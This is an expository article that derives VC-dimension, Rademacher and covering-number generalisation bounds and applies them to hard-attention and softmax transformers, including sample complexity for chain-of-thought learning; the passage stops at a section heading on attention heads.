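# VC-dimension and Rademacher bounds for large transformer models: how they are derived and what they say about test performance

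## Background: what a generalisation bound is and how capacity enters it

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than it did on its training data. The limit holds with a stated probability and can be computed from the training data and some description of the model, without a test set. The classical description is the model's hypothesis class, the set of all functions its architecture can compute as its weights vary within stated limits. A bound computed from the size or richness of that class is a capacity bound. The two main kinds measure richness by the VC dimension, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, and by the Rademacher complexity, which entered the subject around 2000. Both predate the transformer, the neural-network architecture behind large language models.

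Suppose that a training set consists of m examples z_1, …, z_m, each an independent draw from the same source. For a language model, an example is a document or a sequence of text. A loss ℓ(f, z) measures how badly the function f predicts the example z; for a yes-or-no question it might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Three quantities follow:

training loss: R̂(f) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(f, z_i)

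expected loss: R(f) = the mean of ℓ(f, z) over a fresh draw z from the source

generalisation gap: R(f) − R̂(f)

We can compute the empirical risk R̂(f) from the data, but not the true risk R(f), which depends on the whole distribution the data were drawn from. A bound on the gap between them lets us turn R̂(f) into a guarantee about R(f).

### One fixed function

Start with the easy case, in which somebody picks f before looking at the data. The losses ℓ(f, z_i) are then m independent numbers with mean R(f). If they all lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray from that mean:

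Pr[ R(f) − R̂(f) > ε ] ≤ exp(−2mε²)

Set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points of error. This term doesn't depend on f, so it is the same whether f is a threshold on one number or a network with a trillion weights.

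This is why held-out test sets work. A model trained on one sample is a fixed function with respect to a second, independent sample. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, grants that such a bound is about as tight as possible, but objects that it explains nothing, because it amounts to saying that the model does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. A more interesting guarantee would use only the training data.

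### Why a trained model needs more

The argument above does not hold for a model trained on z_1, …, z_m. Its weights depend on those examples, so its losses on them are no longer independent draws with mean R(f), and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

Nagarajan has a helpful way to picture the failure. Each function has its own set of unlucky samples, on which its training loss is misleadingly low. By Hoeffding's inequality each of these sets has probability at most δ. But different functions have different unlucky samples, and training picks the function after the sample has arrived. Nothing in the inequality rules out that every sample is unlucky for the very function that training picks from it. (A lookup table that stores the training examples and guesses everywhere else is such a case: zero training error, and no skill at all on new data.)

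Selecting the best of many classifiers can produce a training error well below the expected error, even without any memorising. If 1,000 classifiers answer yes or no by coin flip and each is scored on ten examples, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. Such a classifier has zero training error but an expected error of one half.

The repair is to require an accurate training loss for every function in the class at once. Let H be a class with a finite number |H| of functions. The probability that at least one of them has a gap above ε is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, a step that goes by the name of the union bound:

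Pr[ some h in H has R(h) − R̂(h) > ε ] ≤ |H| · exp(−2mε²)

Solving for ε as before, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

The inequality covers whichever function training picks, because that function belongs to H. Uniform convergence is the general property that training loss is close to expected loss for all functions in a class simultaneously. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove the two-sided version of the inequality, with 2|H| in place of |H|. They also show that if every function's training loss is within ε/2 of its expected loss, then the function with the lowest training loss has an expected loss within ε of the best in the class.

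The number of functions in the class enters the bound only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a free choice among a million functions raises the allowance from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points. Neural networks form far larger classes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David estimate their size with a "discretization trick". If a computer stores each of the P weights in 64 bits, the class has at most 2^(64P) members, so ln|H| is at most about 44P. The allowance then drops below 100 percentage points only when there are more than about 22 examples per weight. At 16 bits per weight, the figure is five or six. This dependence on the number format is an obvious defect, and the textbook presents the trick only as a rough estimate.

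The union bound can divide the failure probability unequally among the functions in H. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a version in which each function h receives a weight π(h), fixed before the data arrive, and ln(1/π(h)) replaces ln|H|. Equal weights give the formula above. Unequal weights can give a small bound on the gap for a heavily weighted function even when the class is enormous, which is the starting point of compression bounds. The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity have no such weights, and Wilson objects that both therefore penalise the size of the whole class regardless of which function training selects.

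### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If weights are real numbers, H is infinite and ln|H| is useless. But many functions in H give the same answers on any given sample. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "answer yes if x is below a", one for each real number a. On m distinct points they produce only m + 1 different patterns of answers, because the pattern depends only on how many of the points are below a.

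We can measure the capacity of a class of yes-or-no functions by counting the patterns of labels it can produce on a set of points. The class *shatters* a set of n points if it can produce all 2^n possible patterns. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

The standard example is the class of straight lines in the plane, where a line labels everything on one side "plus" and everything on the other side "minus". Take the three corners of a triangle. A line can cut off any one corner from the other two, with either side as plus, and that makes six labellings; leaving all three on the same side makes the remaining two. So lines shatter three points. (Three points in a row would not do, but one good set is enough.)

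No set of four points can be separated by a line under every possible labelling. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them, because any side of a line that contains the three corners also contains the inner point. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* gives n + 1 for hyperplanes in n dimensions.

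In that case the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, and also Mohri, give the example of a sine wave with adjustable frequency, which has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labelling of suitably placed points. The VC dimension of a neural network depends on both the number of weights and the operations between them.

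What makes the VC dimension useful is a result known as Sauer's lemma. Write v for the VC dimension. On any m points with m ≥ v, the class produces at most (em/v)^v patterns, where e ≈ 2.718. Up to v points the number of patterns can double with each new point; beyond v it grows only like a power of m. The logarithm of the number of patterns is then about v · ln(em/v), and this can do the work that ln|H| did for a finite class. The resulting bound for the error rate, in Mohri's version, is

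R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 2v · ln(em/v) / m ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

for every h in H, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For yes-or-no classification, the VC bound cannot be improved much without further assumptions. Finite VC dimension is necessary as well as sufficient for uniform convergence, and Mohri quotes a matching lower bound: for any learning algorithm, there is some data source on which, with probability at least 1/64, its error exceeds the best in the class by more than √(v/(320m)). The proof uses a source that draws examples from a shattered set and gives them nearly random labels. Human language is very different from such a source, so the theorem leaves open how well a class of high VC dimension does on text.

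### Rademacher complexity

The reasoning so far is incomplete, because counting patterns on the sample controls the training loss, while the expected loss also depends on points outside the sample. Rademacher complexity supplies the missing step, and it measures capacity in a way that takes account of the actual data.

Let F be a class of real-valued functions. Attach to each example a random sign σ_i, plus or minus one with equal probability, and look for the function whose values line up best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity on the sample S is the average quality of the best match:

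Rad_S(F) = E_σ [ max over f in F of (1/m) · Σ σ_i f(z_i) ]

Strictly, the score uses a supremum, since an infinite class may have no maximum. A single fixed function scores zero, because the signs cancel on average. A class of functions with values ±1 that shatters the sample scores 1, the highest possible.

To bound the gap, let F be the class of losses z ↦ ℓ(h, z), with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

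R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 · Rad_S(F) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

If one uses the average of Rad_S(F) over all samples of size m instead, the last term shrinks to √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

To sketch the proof, let Φ be the largest gap over the class. Changing one training example moves Φ by at most 1/m, so Φ stays near its mean by McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's. To bound the mean, we replace the expected loss with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample z'_1, …, z'_m from the same source. The gap becomes an average of differences ℓ(h, z'_i) − ℓ(h, z_i). Swapping z_i and z'_i flips the sign of their difference but leaves the mean unchanged, because both come from the same source, so we can insert a random sign σ_i in front of each term. Splitting the sum into its two halves gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2, and this complexity depends only on how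 the class behaves on finite samples.

The VC bound now follows in two lines. Massart's lemma limits the Rademacher complexity of N functions, with values of size at most s on the sample, to s · √(2 ln N / m). Put in the number of patterns from Sauer's lemma and the VC term appears. (The factor 2 goes away because the zero-one loss of a ±1 classifier has half the Rademacher complexity of the classifier itself.)

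A class that can fit every labelling of its training inputs has Rademacher complexity 1. The middle term of the bound then equals 1, which makes the bound uninformative for every function in the class, including those that would do very well on new data. But Rademacher complexity need not grow with the number of weights. For linear functions x ↦ w·x with the length of w at most B and the length of every input at most r, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that it is at most Br/√m. This limit does not depend on the dimension of w, which could be infinite. Norm-based bounds for neural networks, which use the sizes of the weight matrices instead of the number of weights, are attempts to extend this result to deeper functions.

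If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit change in the model's output, a further lemma shows that the Rademacher complexity of the losses is at most ρ times that of the outputs. The zero-one loss fails this condition because it jumps between 0 and 1, so norm-based bounds for classifiers usually replace it with a version that changes gradually and also penalises correct answers given by a narrow margin.

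Mohri notes that computing Rad_S(F) directly is usually intractable, because each draw of signs requires finding the function in F that best fits those signs. In practice, theorists bound it from above.

### Covering numbers and chaining

When the functions in a class vary continuously, the covering number N(ε) usually takes the place of the class size |H|. It is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them at every point of the sample. Bounds for attention also use covering numbers.

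The direct way to use it is to pick one resolution ε. Suppose function values lie between −1 and 1. Every f is a member of the cover plus an error of at most ε, so by Massart's lemma

Rad_S(F) ≤ ε + √( 2 ln N(ε) / m )

For many classes with bounded norms, ln N(ε) grows like C/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where C is a constant. The best choice of ε then gives a bound proportional to (C/m)^(1/4). This bound shrinks slowly as m grows, since halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

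Chaining, a technique due to Richard Dudley, recovers the faster rate by using many resolutions together. Take covers at ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Approximate f by its nearest neighbour in the coarsest cover, then add the step to its nearest neighbour in the next one, and continue. The steps at level k are numerous, up to N(2^(−k))² of them when one multiplies the sizes of neighbouring covers, but each is small, at most 3 · 2^(−k), and Massart's lemma scales with size. Adding up K levels,

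Rad_S(F) ≤ 2^(−K) + (6/√m) · Σ 2^(−k) · √( ln N(2^(−k)) ), summed over k = 1, …, K

When ln N(ε) = C/ε², every term in the sum equals √C, and the total is 2^(−K) + 6K · √(C/m). Setting K to about half the base-2 logarithm of m/C makes the first term about √(C/m). The bound is then of order √(C/m) times a logarithm, so halving it takes roughly four times the data.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) state this as a lemma in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. Suppose the outputs have size at most A, the loss is bounded and changes by at most ρ per unit change in output, and ln N(ε) ≤ C/ε² on every sample. Then the gap is at most a constant times ρ · √(C/m) · (1 + ln(A√(m/C))), plus a Hoeffding-type term for the failure probability. Bounding a network's gap therefore reduces to finding C.

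### The transformer as a hypothesis class

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of V entries. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width, so a context of T tokens becomes a matrix X with T rows and d columns.

The distinctive component is the attention head. It multiplies each row of X by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to obtain a query, a key and a value for every position. To update one position, the head takes the inner product of that position's query with the key at every position in the context. This yields T scores s_1, …, s_T. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

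a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_T))

The output is the average of the values under these weights. For all positions together, it is softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ) · XW_V, with the softmax applied to each row. If the scores are far apart, nearly all the weight goes to the value with the highest score. The limiting case is hard attention, which some theorists prefer because it avoids the exponential.

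A full layer runs several heads in parallel, then applies a feed-forward layer to each position separately. The feed-forward layer is typically two more weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The model also has normalisation steps, some encoding of word order, and residual connections, which add a component's input to its output. Edelman and colleagues leave these parts out of their basic definition and treat them separately. A transformer stacks L such layers, then converts the vector at a position into V scores, which another softmax turns into probabilities for the next token.

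A transformer applies the same matrices at every position, so doubling the context length T adds no weights, except for position encodings in designs that learn them. It does double the input that the function can depend on, and the parameter count P alone does not determine whether capacity grows with T. The hypothesis class is the set of functions the model can compute as the P weights take all possible values or, for norm-based bounds, all values that satisfy given limits on the matrices.

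### Vacuous bounds, and the conditions on all of them

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a bound that puts a model's expected error below 130% is true but uninformative. Such a bound is called vacuous. Even with zero training error, the VC bound above is vacuous unless there are more than about five training examples per unit of VC dimension. Nagarajan uses a cruder rule, that the generalisation gap is of order √(P/m), which exceeds 1 when a network has more weights (P) than training examples (m).

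Language models need a different threshold for when a bound is vacuous, because their usual loss is not an error rate. The loss on a token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of V tokens gives a loss of ln V per token, which is about 10.8 nats for V = 50,000. An untrained model can achieve this, so a bound on expected loss is vacuous at 10.8 nats or above. If a model has a training loss of 3 nats, a bound on the gap between training and expected loss must therefore be below 7.8 nats to be useful.

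A vacuous bound may still be informative. Nagarajan suggests checking whether it changes in parallel with the true gap as the training set grows, the labels get noisier or the network gets wider. This standard is less strict than numerical tightness, but a bound can fail it too.

Every bound here rests on three conditions. The first is that the examples are independent, which both Hoeffding's inequality and the swapping step in the Rademacher proof require. Tokens within a document depend heavily on one another, so m has to count documents or separately drawn sequences, which are far fewer than the D training tokens (some compression bounds avoid this restriction). If a web crawl contains near-copies of the same page, even the number of documents overstates the number of independent examples.

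The loss must also be bounded. If it ranges over an interval of length b instead of 1, the allowance in Hoeffding's inequality grows by a factor of b. Next-token loss has no upper limit, because the probability p that the model assigns to the correct token can be arbitrarily close to zero. One remedy is to mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary. If the uniform distribution has weight α, p is at least α/V and the loss is at most ln(V/α), which is about 13 nats for V = 50,000 and α = 0.1.

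Finally, the bounds apply only when the test data come from the same source as the training data, because R(f) is the average loss over that source. If a model is trained on web pages and tested on hospital notes, its expected loss on the notes is a different quantity, and the inequalities above do not bound it.

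## The VC dimension of a transformer

The VC dimension is finite for every network design below, but it can exceed the number of weights by a large factor that depends on the network's depth and the nonlinear functions between its layers. Theorists derived most of these results for feed-forward networks, which have no attention, and the proof for hard attention extends the same method.

The VC dimension is defined for yes-or-no functions, so in this section a network answers "yes" if its final output is positive and "no" otherwise. The results are growth rates. O(x) means at most some constant times x, and Ω(x) means at least some constant times x. The proofs rarely give the constants' values.

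### Feed-forward networks

Each unit in a feed-forward network forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to it. If that function is a step from 0 to 1, the largest possible VC dimension of a network with P weights grows like P log P, whatever its depth. Depth does matter for the more common rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with L layers is at most O(PL log P), and that some ReLU networks reach Ω(PL log(P/L)). These two rates agree up to a constant factor unless L is almost as large as P.

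P weights can produce every labelling of far more than P points because a weight is a real number, and a real number can hold many bits. The lower-bound proof uses this fact in a technique called bit extraction. It divides the points into g groups of k and stores each group's labels as the binary digits of a single weight. For example, the labels 1, 0, 1, 1 for a group of four points become 0.1011. The network's input gives a point's group and its position within that group. The first layer selects the group's number, later layers extract its digits, and the network outputs the digit at the given position. All groups share the layers that extract the digits, so each additional group of k labels needs only one more weight.

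Depth limits k, the number of binary digits the network can extract. If extracting one digit takes a few layers, L layers can extract a number of digits proportional to L, which gives a network with P parameters a VC dimension of order PL. Bartlett and colleagues improved this bound by a logarithmic factor by extracting several digits at a time. They also proved that the technique can't give a bound of higher order, because a ReLU network that recovers the last of k binary digits must satisfy k = O(L log(P/L)).

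Their upper bound has a sharper form that replaces L with an average depth. Each weight counts once for every layer from its own to the output, so weights near the input add more to the bound than those near the output. If all layers have the same number of weights, the average is about L/2.

### The upper bound for hard attention

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, extended this theory to transformers with hard attention. In their model, each attention head finds the highest-scoring position among those up to the current one and copies the value there, or averages the values if several positions tie. ReLU feed-forward layers follow. The model may have any number of heads, residual connections and an arbitrary but fixed position encoding. It has no layer normalisation. The weights can be any real numbers, and the arithmetic is exact. For every such architecture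 with at least as many weights as layers,

VC dimension ≤ O(PL · log(TP))

The bound differs from the one for ReLU networks only in having the context length T inside the logarithm. For a model with P = 10⁹ weights, extending the context from a thousand tokens to a million increases log(TP) by 25%.

The proof fixes n input sequences and treats the final output on each one as a function of the P weights. We want to know how many different patterns of n yes-or-no answers appear as the weights vary. If the architecture shatters the n sequences, all 2^n patterns must appear.

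For polynomials, a theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968 supplies the count. With a single weight the idea is simple: K polynomials of degree at most D have at most KD roots between them (leaving aside any that are zero everywhere), so the roots cut the line into at most KD + 1 intervals, and no sign changes inside an interval. With P weights, the roots become surfaces and the intervals become regions. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, Warren's theorem states that K polynomials of degree at most D in P variables, with K ≥ P, have at most

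2 · (2eKD/P)^P

different sign patterns. If K is much larger than P, this is far below the 2^K patterns one could write down.

A transformer's output is not a single polynomial in its weights, because it depends on which position scores highest in each head and whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero. Both depend only on signs. Position p scores higher than position q if the difference between their scores is positive, and a ReLU is active if its input is positive. So we can divide the weight space, one layer at a time, into regions within which all these signs stay the same on all n sequences.

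In the first attention layer, the inputs are fixed, so queries and keys are linear in the weights, and the difference between two scores is a polynomial of low degree. Each of the T query positions has up to about T²/2 pairs of positions to compare, which gives on the order of T³ comparisons for each head and sequence. Each head has its own weights, so there are at most about P heads, and n sequences give on the order of nPT³ polynomials. By Warren's theorem, the signs of these polynomials divide the weight space into at most about (c·nT³D)^P regions, where c is a constant. The factor P in the number of polynomials cancels the P in the denominator of Warren's bound.

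Inside one of these regions, the same positions always have the highest attention score. The attention weights are therefore constants, such as 1 for a single top position or 1/2 for each of two tied positions, and the head's output is a fixed average of value vectors. The entries of each value vector are polynomials in the model's weights, so the entries of the output are too.

The feed-forward layer has at most about nTP ReLU inputs, counting every unit at every position of every sequence. We divide each region again according to the signs of these inputs. Within each smaller region, every ReLU either outputs its input polynomial unchanged or outputs zero.

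Within each region, the vectors that enter the second layer are now polynomials in the weights, so we can make the same two cuts again there, and repeat this for each later layer. Each layer adds only a constant to the degree of these vectors, so D remains O(L).

After L layers the number of regions is at most a product of L factors, each roughly of the form (c·nT³L)^P. Inside each region the final output is a polynomial, and one more use of Warren's theorem counts the answers there. If we take logarithms and require 2^n patterns, we get

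n ≤ c′ · PL · (log n + log T + log L)

with another constant c′. Solving for n gives O(PL · log(TPL)), which is O(PL · log(TP)) when L is at most P.

The factor P is the dimension of the weight space, and L appears because the proof partitions that space once or twice per layer. Context length T affects only the number of comparisons in each partition, which grows as T³. The logarithm turns the exponent into a factor of 3, which is absorbed into the constant.

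The bound depends on the polynomials having low degree. Yang and colleagues note that gated ReLUs, which multiply one number by the ReLU of another, can make the degree grow exponentially with the depth L. The logarithm of the degree then grows like L, which raises the bound to roughly PL² · log T. Many current language models use related gated units.

### A transformer that reaches the bound

Edelman and colleagues had already shown that a transformer with a fixed number of weights can have a VC dimension of order log T, where T is the context length. Their result left open whether a long context adds log T to the capacity or multiplies the capacity by log T. Yang and colleagues constructed an architecture that shatters a set of Ω(PL log T) inputs, which shows that the log T factor can be multiplicative.

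Suppose a context has T = 9 positions, where the first eight, numbered 0 to 7, hold data and the last holds a question. In binary, the numbers 0 to 7 are the eight patterns of three bits, so whatever labels we want for three inputs, exactly one position number has those labels as its bits. The labels 1, 0, 1, for example, belong to position 5, because 5 = 1 + 4. We build the three inputs so that the first contains the first bit of every position number, the second contains the second bit and the third contains the third. A head that reads position 5 then returns 1 on the first input, 0 on the second and 1 on the third, so storing the single address 5 in the weights fixes three labels. In general, one address fixes B labels, where B is log₂(T − 1) rounded down.

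To use all L layers, the construction stores L addresses in one weight as successive digits in base 2T, much as bit extraction stores labels as binary digits. The first layer turns this weight into a number r whose nearest integer is the first address. The attention head gives position t the score 2rt − t², which is highest at the position nearest to r, so the head reads that position. The feed-forward layer then subtracts the address from r and multiplies the remainder by 2T, which makes the next address the nearest integer to the new r. The question at the end of the context specifies a layer, and a gate keeps only the bit that the head reads in that layer.

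With g such weights, one for each group of inputs, the architecture shatters g·L·B inputs. It needs on the order of g + L weights in total, since the later layers all do the same simple arithmetic and can be narrow. Choosing g proportional to P gives Ω(PL log T). Transformers also contain ReLU networks as a special case, by letting every position attend only to itself. Taking whichever design has the larger VC dimension gives

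VC dimension ≥ Ω(PL · log(TP/L)) for some architecture with at most P weights and L layers.

The upper bound holds for every architecture in the family, but the lower bound shows only that at least one of them has a VC dimension this large. The retrieval design keeps nearly all its weights in the first layer, as a list of stored numbers, and has very narrow layers above it. A typical language model spreads its weights over many wide layers of equal size. The upper bound still applies to its VC dimension, up to the constant, but the theorem doesn't establish how close it comes to that bound.

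The construction also needs very precise weights. With 32 layers and a context of 4,096 positions, each packed weight holds 32 addresses of 13 bits, or 416 bits. If a model stores each of its P weights in 16 bits, its class contains at most 2^(16P) functions and can't shatter more than 16P inputs at any depth or context length. For deep models with long contexts, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's crude count of stored bits may therefore give a smaller VC dimension than the theorem for real-valued weights.

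### Softmax attention

The proof above does not work for softmax attention, which language models generally use. Softmax gives every position some attention, so there are no winning positions to hold fixed. The amounts are ratios of exponentials that vary smoothly with the weights. The output is not a polynomial in the weights on any region of weight space, however small, so Warren's theorem does not apply.

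This difficulty predates transformers. With two scores a and b, softmax gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + exp(b − a)), which is the sigmoid function of a − b. Many early neural networks used sigmoid units. A softmax transformer can therefore imitate such a network, and the known VC bounds for sigmoid networks are much worse than those for ReLU networks.

*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces Warren's theorem with one by Askold Khovanskii, which limits the number of separate pieces in a set defined by equations that contain both polynomials and exponentials. A method that Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre developed in 1997 for sigmoid networks converts such a limit into a bound on the VC dimension. The logarithm of Khovanskii's limit grows with the square of the number of exponentials. A softmax head computes one exponential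 for each pair of positions, so a transformer has on the order of T² of them. For a fixed architecture, the VC dimension is therefore at most O(T⁴).

Khovanskii's theorem requires every exponent to be linear in the variables, but in a transformer the exponents are complicated functions of the weights. Dooley and colleagues meet this requirement by treating each attention score as a new variable and adding an equation that defines it. They do the same for the divisions in softmax and the square roots in layer normalisation, so their theorem, unlike the hard-attention theorem, covers standard transformers with layer normalisation. The constant in O(T⁴) includes the dependence on everything other than T. In their proof the number of exponentials also includes a factor of up to P, so the constant grows at least as fast as P².

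An older general theorem leads to the same power of T. He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, take it from a textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett. If a function with P parameters takes at most t steps to compute, where a step is an arithmetic operation, a comparison or an exponential, then the VC dimension of its class is at most

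t² · P · (P + 19 log₂(9P))

The number of steps in attention grows as T², so for a fixed architecture the upper bound is again O(T⁴). It does not cover the usual form of layer normalisation, because square roots are not among the permitted steps. He and colleagues were interested in depth. With width and context length fixed, t and P both grow in proportion to L, so the upper bound is of order L⁴. The ReLU networks inside a transformer give a lower bound of only about L².

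The gap in T is also wide. Dooley and colleagues prove a lower bound of Ω(T). They show that one transformer, given a suitable position encoding, can compute any function of a binary string that depends only on how many ones the string contains. If we pick one string for each possible number of ones, these functions can label the strings in every way, which gives the bound. But only the position encoding changes from function to function, while the learned weights stay the same. The encoding contains a freely chosen number for each of the T positions, so linear growth is what one would expect from adding T parameters.

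This argument gives no growth with a fixed position encoding. Softmax approaches hard attention as the scores are scaled up, so the retrieval design suggests a lower bound of order log T in this case, far below T⁴. The upper bound may well be loose. Dooley and colleagues point out that a similar gap has apparently been open since 1998 for recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time.

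Even a loose upper bound on VC dimension can prove that transformers of a fixed size cannot compute some functions. Call a function of a string symmetric if it depends only on how often each symbol occurs, not on their order. With six symbols and strings of length T, the number of possible sets of counts grows as T⁵, and at T = 100 there are about 97 million. A symmetric function can assign yes or no to each set of counts independently, so the class of all symmetric functions on six symbols has a VC dimension of order T⁵. Transformers of a fixed size have a VC dimension of at most O(T⁴). For long enough strings, there are therefore symmetric functions on six symbols that no transformer of that size can compute, whatever its weights and position encoding, even if these are chosen separately for each length. Because the argument only counts functions, it doesn't identify a specific example,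 and the functions that transformers can't compute may not be computable by any program.

Dooley and colleagues use the same tools to prove a limit on what a transformer can do with infinite precision. A fixed transformer can't read out the b-th binary digit of a real number in its input when b grows faster than T⁴.

The softmax result gives a weak guarantee about learning. It bounds the generalisation gap by roughly T²/√m, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the architecture. The corresponding bound for hard attention is √(log T / m). At T = 1,000, it takes at least on the order of 10¹² training sequences to bring the softmax bound below 100%.

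### Learning from chains of thought

So far the model has given a single answer, but many language models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A long chain has many places to go wrong, so one might expect learning to produce a chain of 10,000 tokens to take far more examples than learning to produce one.

Joshi and colleagues proposed a framework for this question in 2025. A next-token function reads a prompt, appends a token, and repeats this on the extended text until it has added R tokens. The last token is the answer. Each training example consists of a prompt and the complete trace of R tokens. The learner looks for a function in the class that correctly predicts every token of every training trace, given the true tokens before it. The framework assumes that such a function exists. This procedure is an idealised form of teacher forcing, the usual way to train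 language models.

For hard-attention transformers, Yang and colleagues proved that this learner brings the probability of a wrong answer below ε, with confidence 1 − δ, once the number of training traces reaches

m = O( (PL · log(TP) · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε )

Here T is the length of the prompt and the trace together, and the vocabulary may be no larger than some fixed power of P. The number of examples thus grows only with the logarithm of the trace length. (These are whole traces. The number of tokens in them still grows in proportion to R.)

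The same counting argument explains this. A set of n traces of R tokens each contains nR next-token predictions, each from a known prefix, and these predictions determine which traces the function reproduces in full. Dividing the weight space according to the predictions on nR contexts instead of n puts an extra factor of R inside the logarithm, which increases the bound only slightly.

Yang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, even a cleverer learner can't use the traces to get by with many fewer examples. They construct transformers that write out a table of all bit patterns as their chain of thought and look up the answer in it at the last step. The row to look up is stored in the weights and has no effect on the earlier tokens. Every target function therefore produces the same trace up to the final token, so a learner can't use the trace to infer the answers to prompts outside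 the training set. For the worst architecture of a given size, any learner needs Ω(PL · log(TP/L) / ε) examples, which makes training on complete traces optimal up to constants and a factor of log(1/ε). Like the lower bound on the VC dimension, this one applies to specially built architectures.

The logarithm in the bound for transformers comes from the growth of the next-token class with context length, not from the repeated generation of tokens. A transformer that reads longer contexts belongs to a richer class of next-token functions, and by the results above, the VC dimension of that class can grow with log T. The bound is therefore consistent with a result by Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), who proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that for any fixed class of next-token functions with finite VC dimension, the number of complete traces needed does not depend on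 R.

Avoiding any further dependence on R can require a different learner. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, cite a class for which a learner that picks a single function fitting all the traces may need a number of examples proportional to log R. They instead train several functions on random resamples of the data and choose each token by majority vote. With two possible tokens and a class of VC dimension v, this method needs O((v + log(1/δ))/ε) examples, the best possible rate. For traces of 10,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, 19 functions are enough.

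If the learner sees only prompts and final answers, the number of examples it needs can increase much more with the trace length R. Joshi and colleagues proved that this number grows at most linearly with R, and Hanneke and colleagues added that almost any growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some hypothesis class. Yang and colleagues leave the rate for transformers open.

All the guarantees for complete traces assume that some function in the class reproduces every trace exactly, so each prompt has only one correct trace. Real training data contain mistakes and many different solutions to the same problem, so the theorems don't cover such data.

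### What the VC dimension ignores

Yang and colleagues explicitly set aside the computational problem of finding a function that fits the data. Their bounds apply to any such function, including the worst one. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and adjusts them gradually, so it seems very unlikely to arrive at a weight whose 416 bits encode 32 addresses, but that setting counts toward the VC dimension like any other.

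The VC dimension is a maximum over all possible inputs, so an architecture has the same VC dimension whether the training data are encyclopaedia articles or random strings. The inputs in the lower-bound proof are lists of binary numbers with arbitrary labels. The bounds also concern only whether the chosen answer or token is right, whereas the usual loss for language models depends on the probability of the correct token.

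The bounds also do not depend on the size of the weights. The retrieval design multiplies a remainder by 2T at every layer, so over 32 layers with T = 4,096 it can magnify a tiny difference by a factor of 2^416. Norm-based bounds limit how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector, so they can penalise or exclude such functions.

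## A norm-based bound for one attention head

Norm-based bounds can be independent of the number of weights because a function with small weights changes slowly as its weights change, so a modest number of functions can approximate all the others.

For example, suppose the functions are x ↦ wx, with inputs between −1 and 1 and a single weight w between −B and B. If we choose representatives whose weights are 2ε apart, every function lies within ε of one of them. This takes about B/ε representatives, so reducing B to a tenth of its value reduces their number to about a tenth.

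A cover only has to be accurate on the sample, so for linear functions it can be much smaller than a grid over all d weights. The logarithm of the number of points in such a grid is at least proportional to d. Suppose that w has length at most B and that the sample consists of n vectors of length at most 1. To build a substitute w′ for w, we start with w′ = 0. If w·x and w′·x differ by more than ε at some sample point x, we add εx to w′ or subtract it, whichever brings w′·x closer to w·x. We repeat this until no such point is left.

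Each correction lowers the squared distance between w and w′ by at least ε². That squared distance is at most B² at the start, so there are at most B²/ε² corrections. At every step there are 2n possible corrections (n points, two directions), plus the option of stopping. The number of possible results therefore satisfies

ln N(ε) ≤ (B²/ε²) · ln(2n + 1)

The right-hand side does not depend on the dimension d. For B = 1, ε = 0.1 and a billion sample points, it is about 2,100. For a grid over a million weights at the same resolution, the logarithm of the number of grid points would be at least 2.3 million.

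Tong Zhang published covering bounds of this form for linear functions in 2002, and Edelman and colleagues built their bound for attention on them. They had to extend the bounds through the softmax without introducing a factor of T.

### The head as a formula

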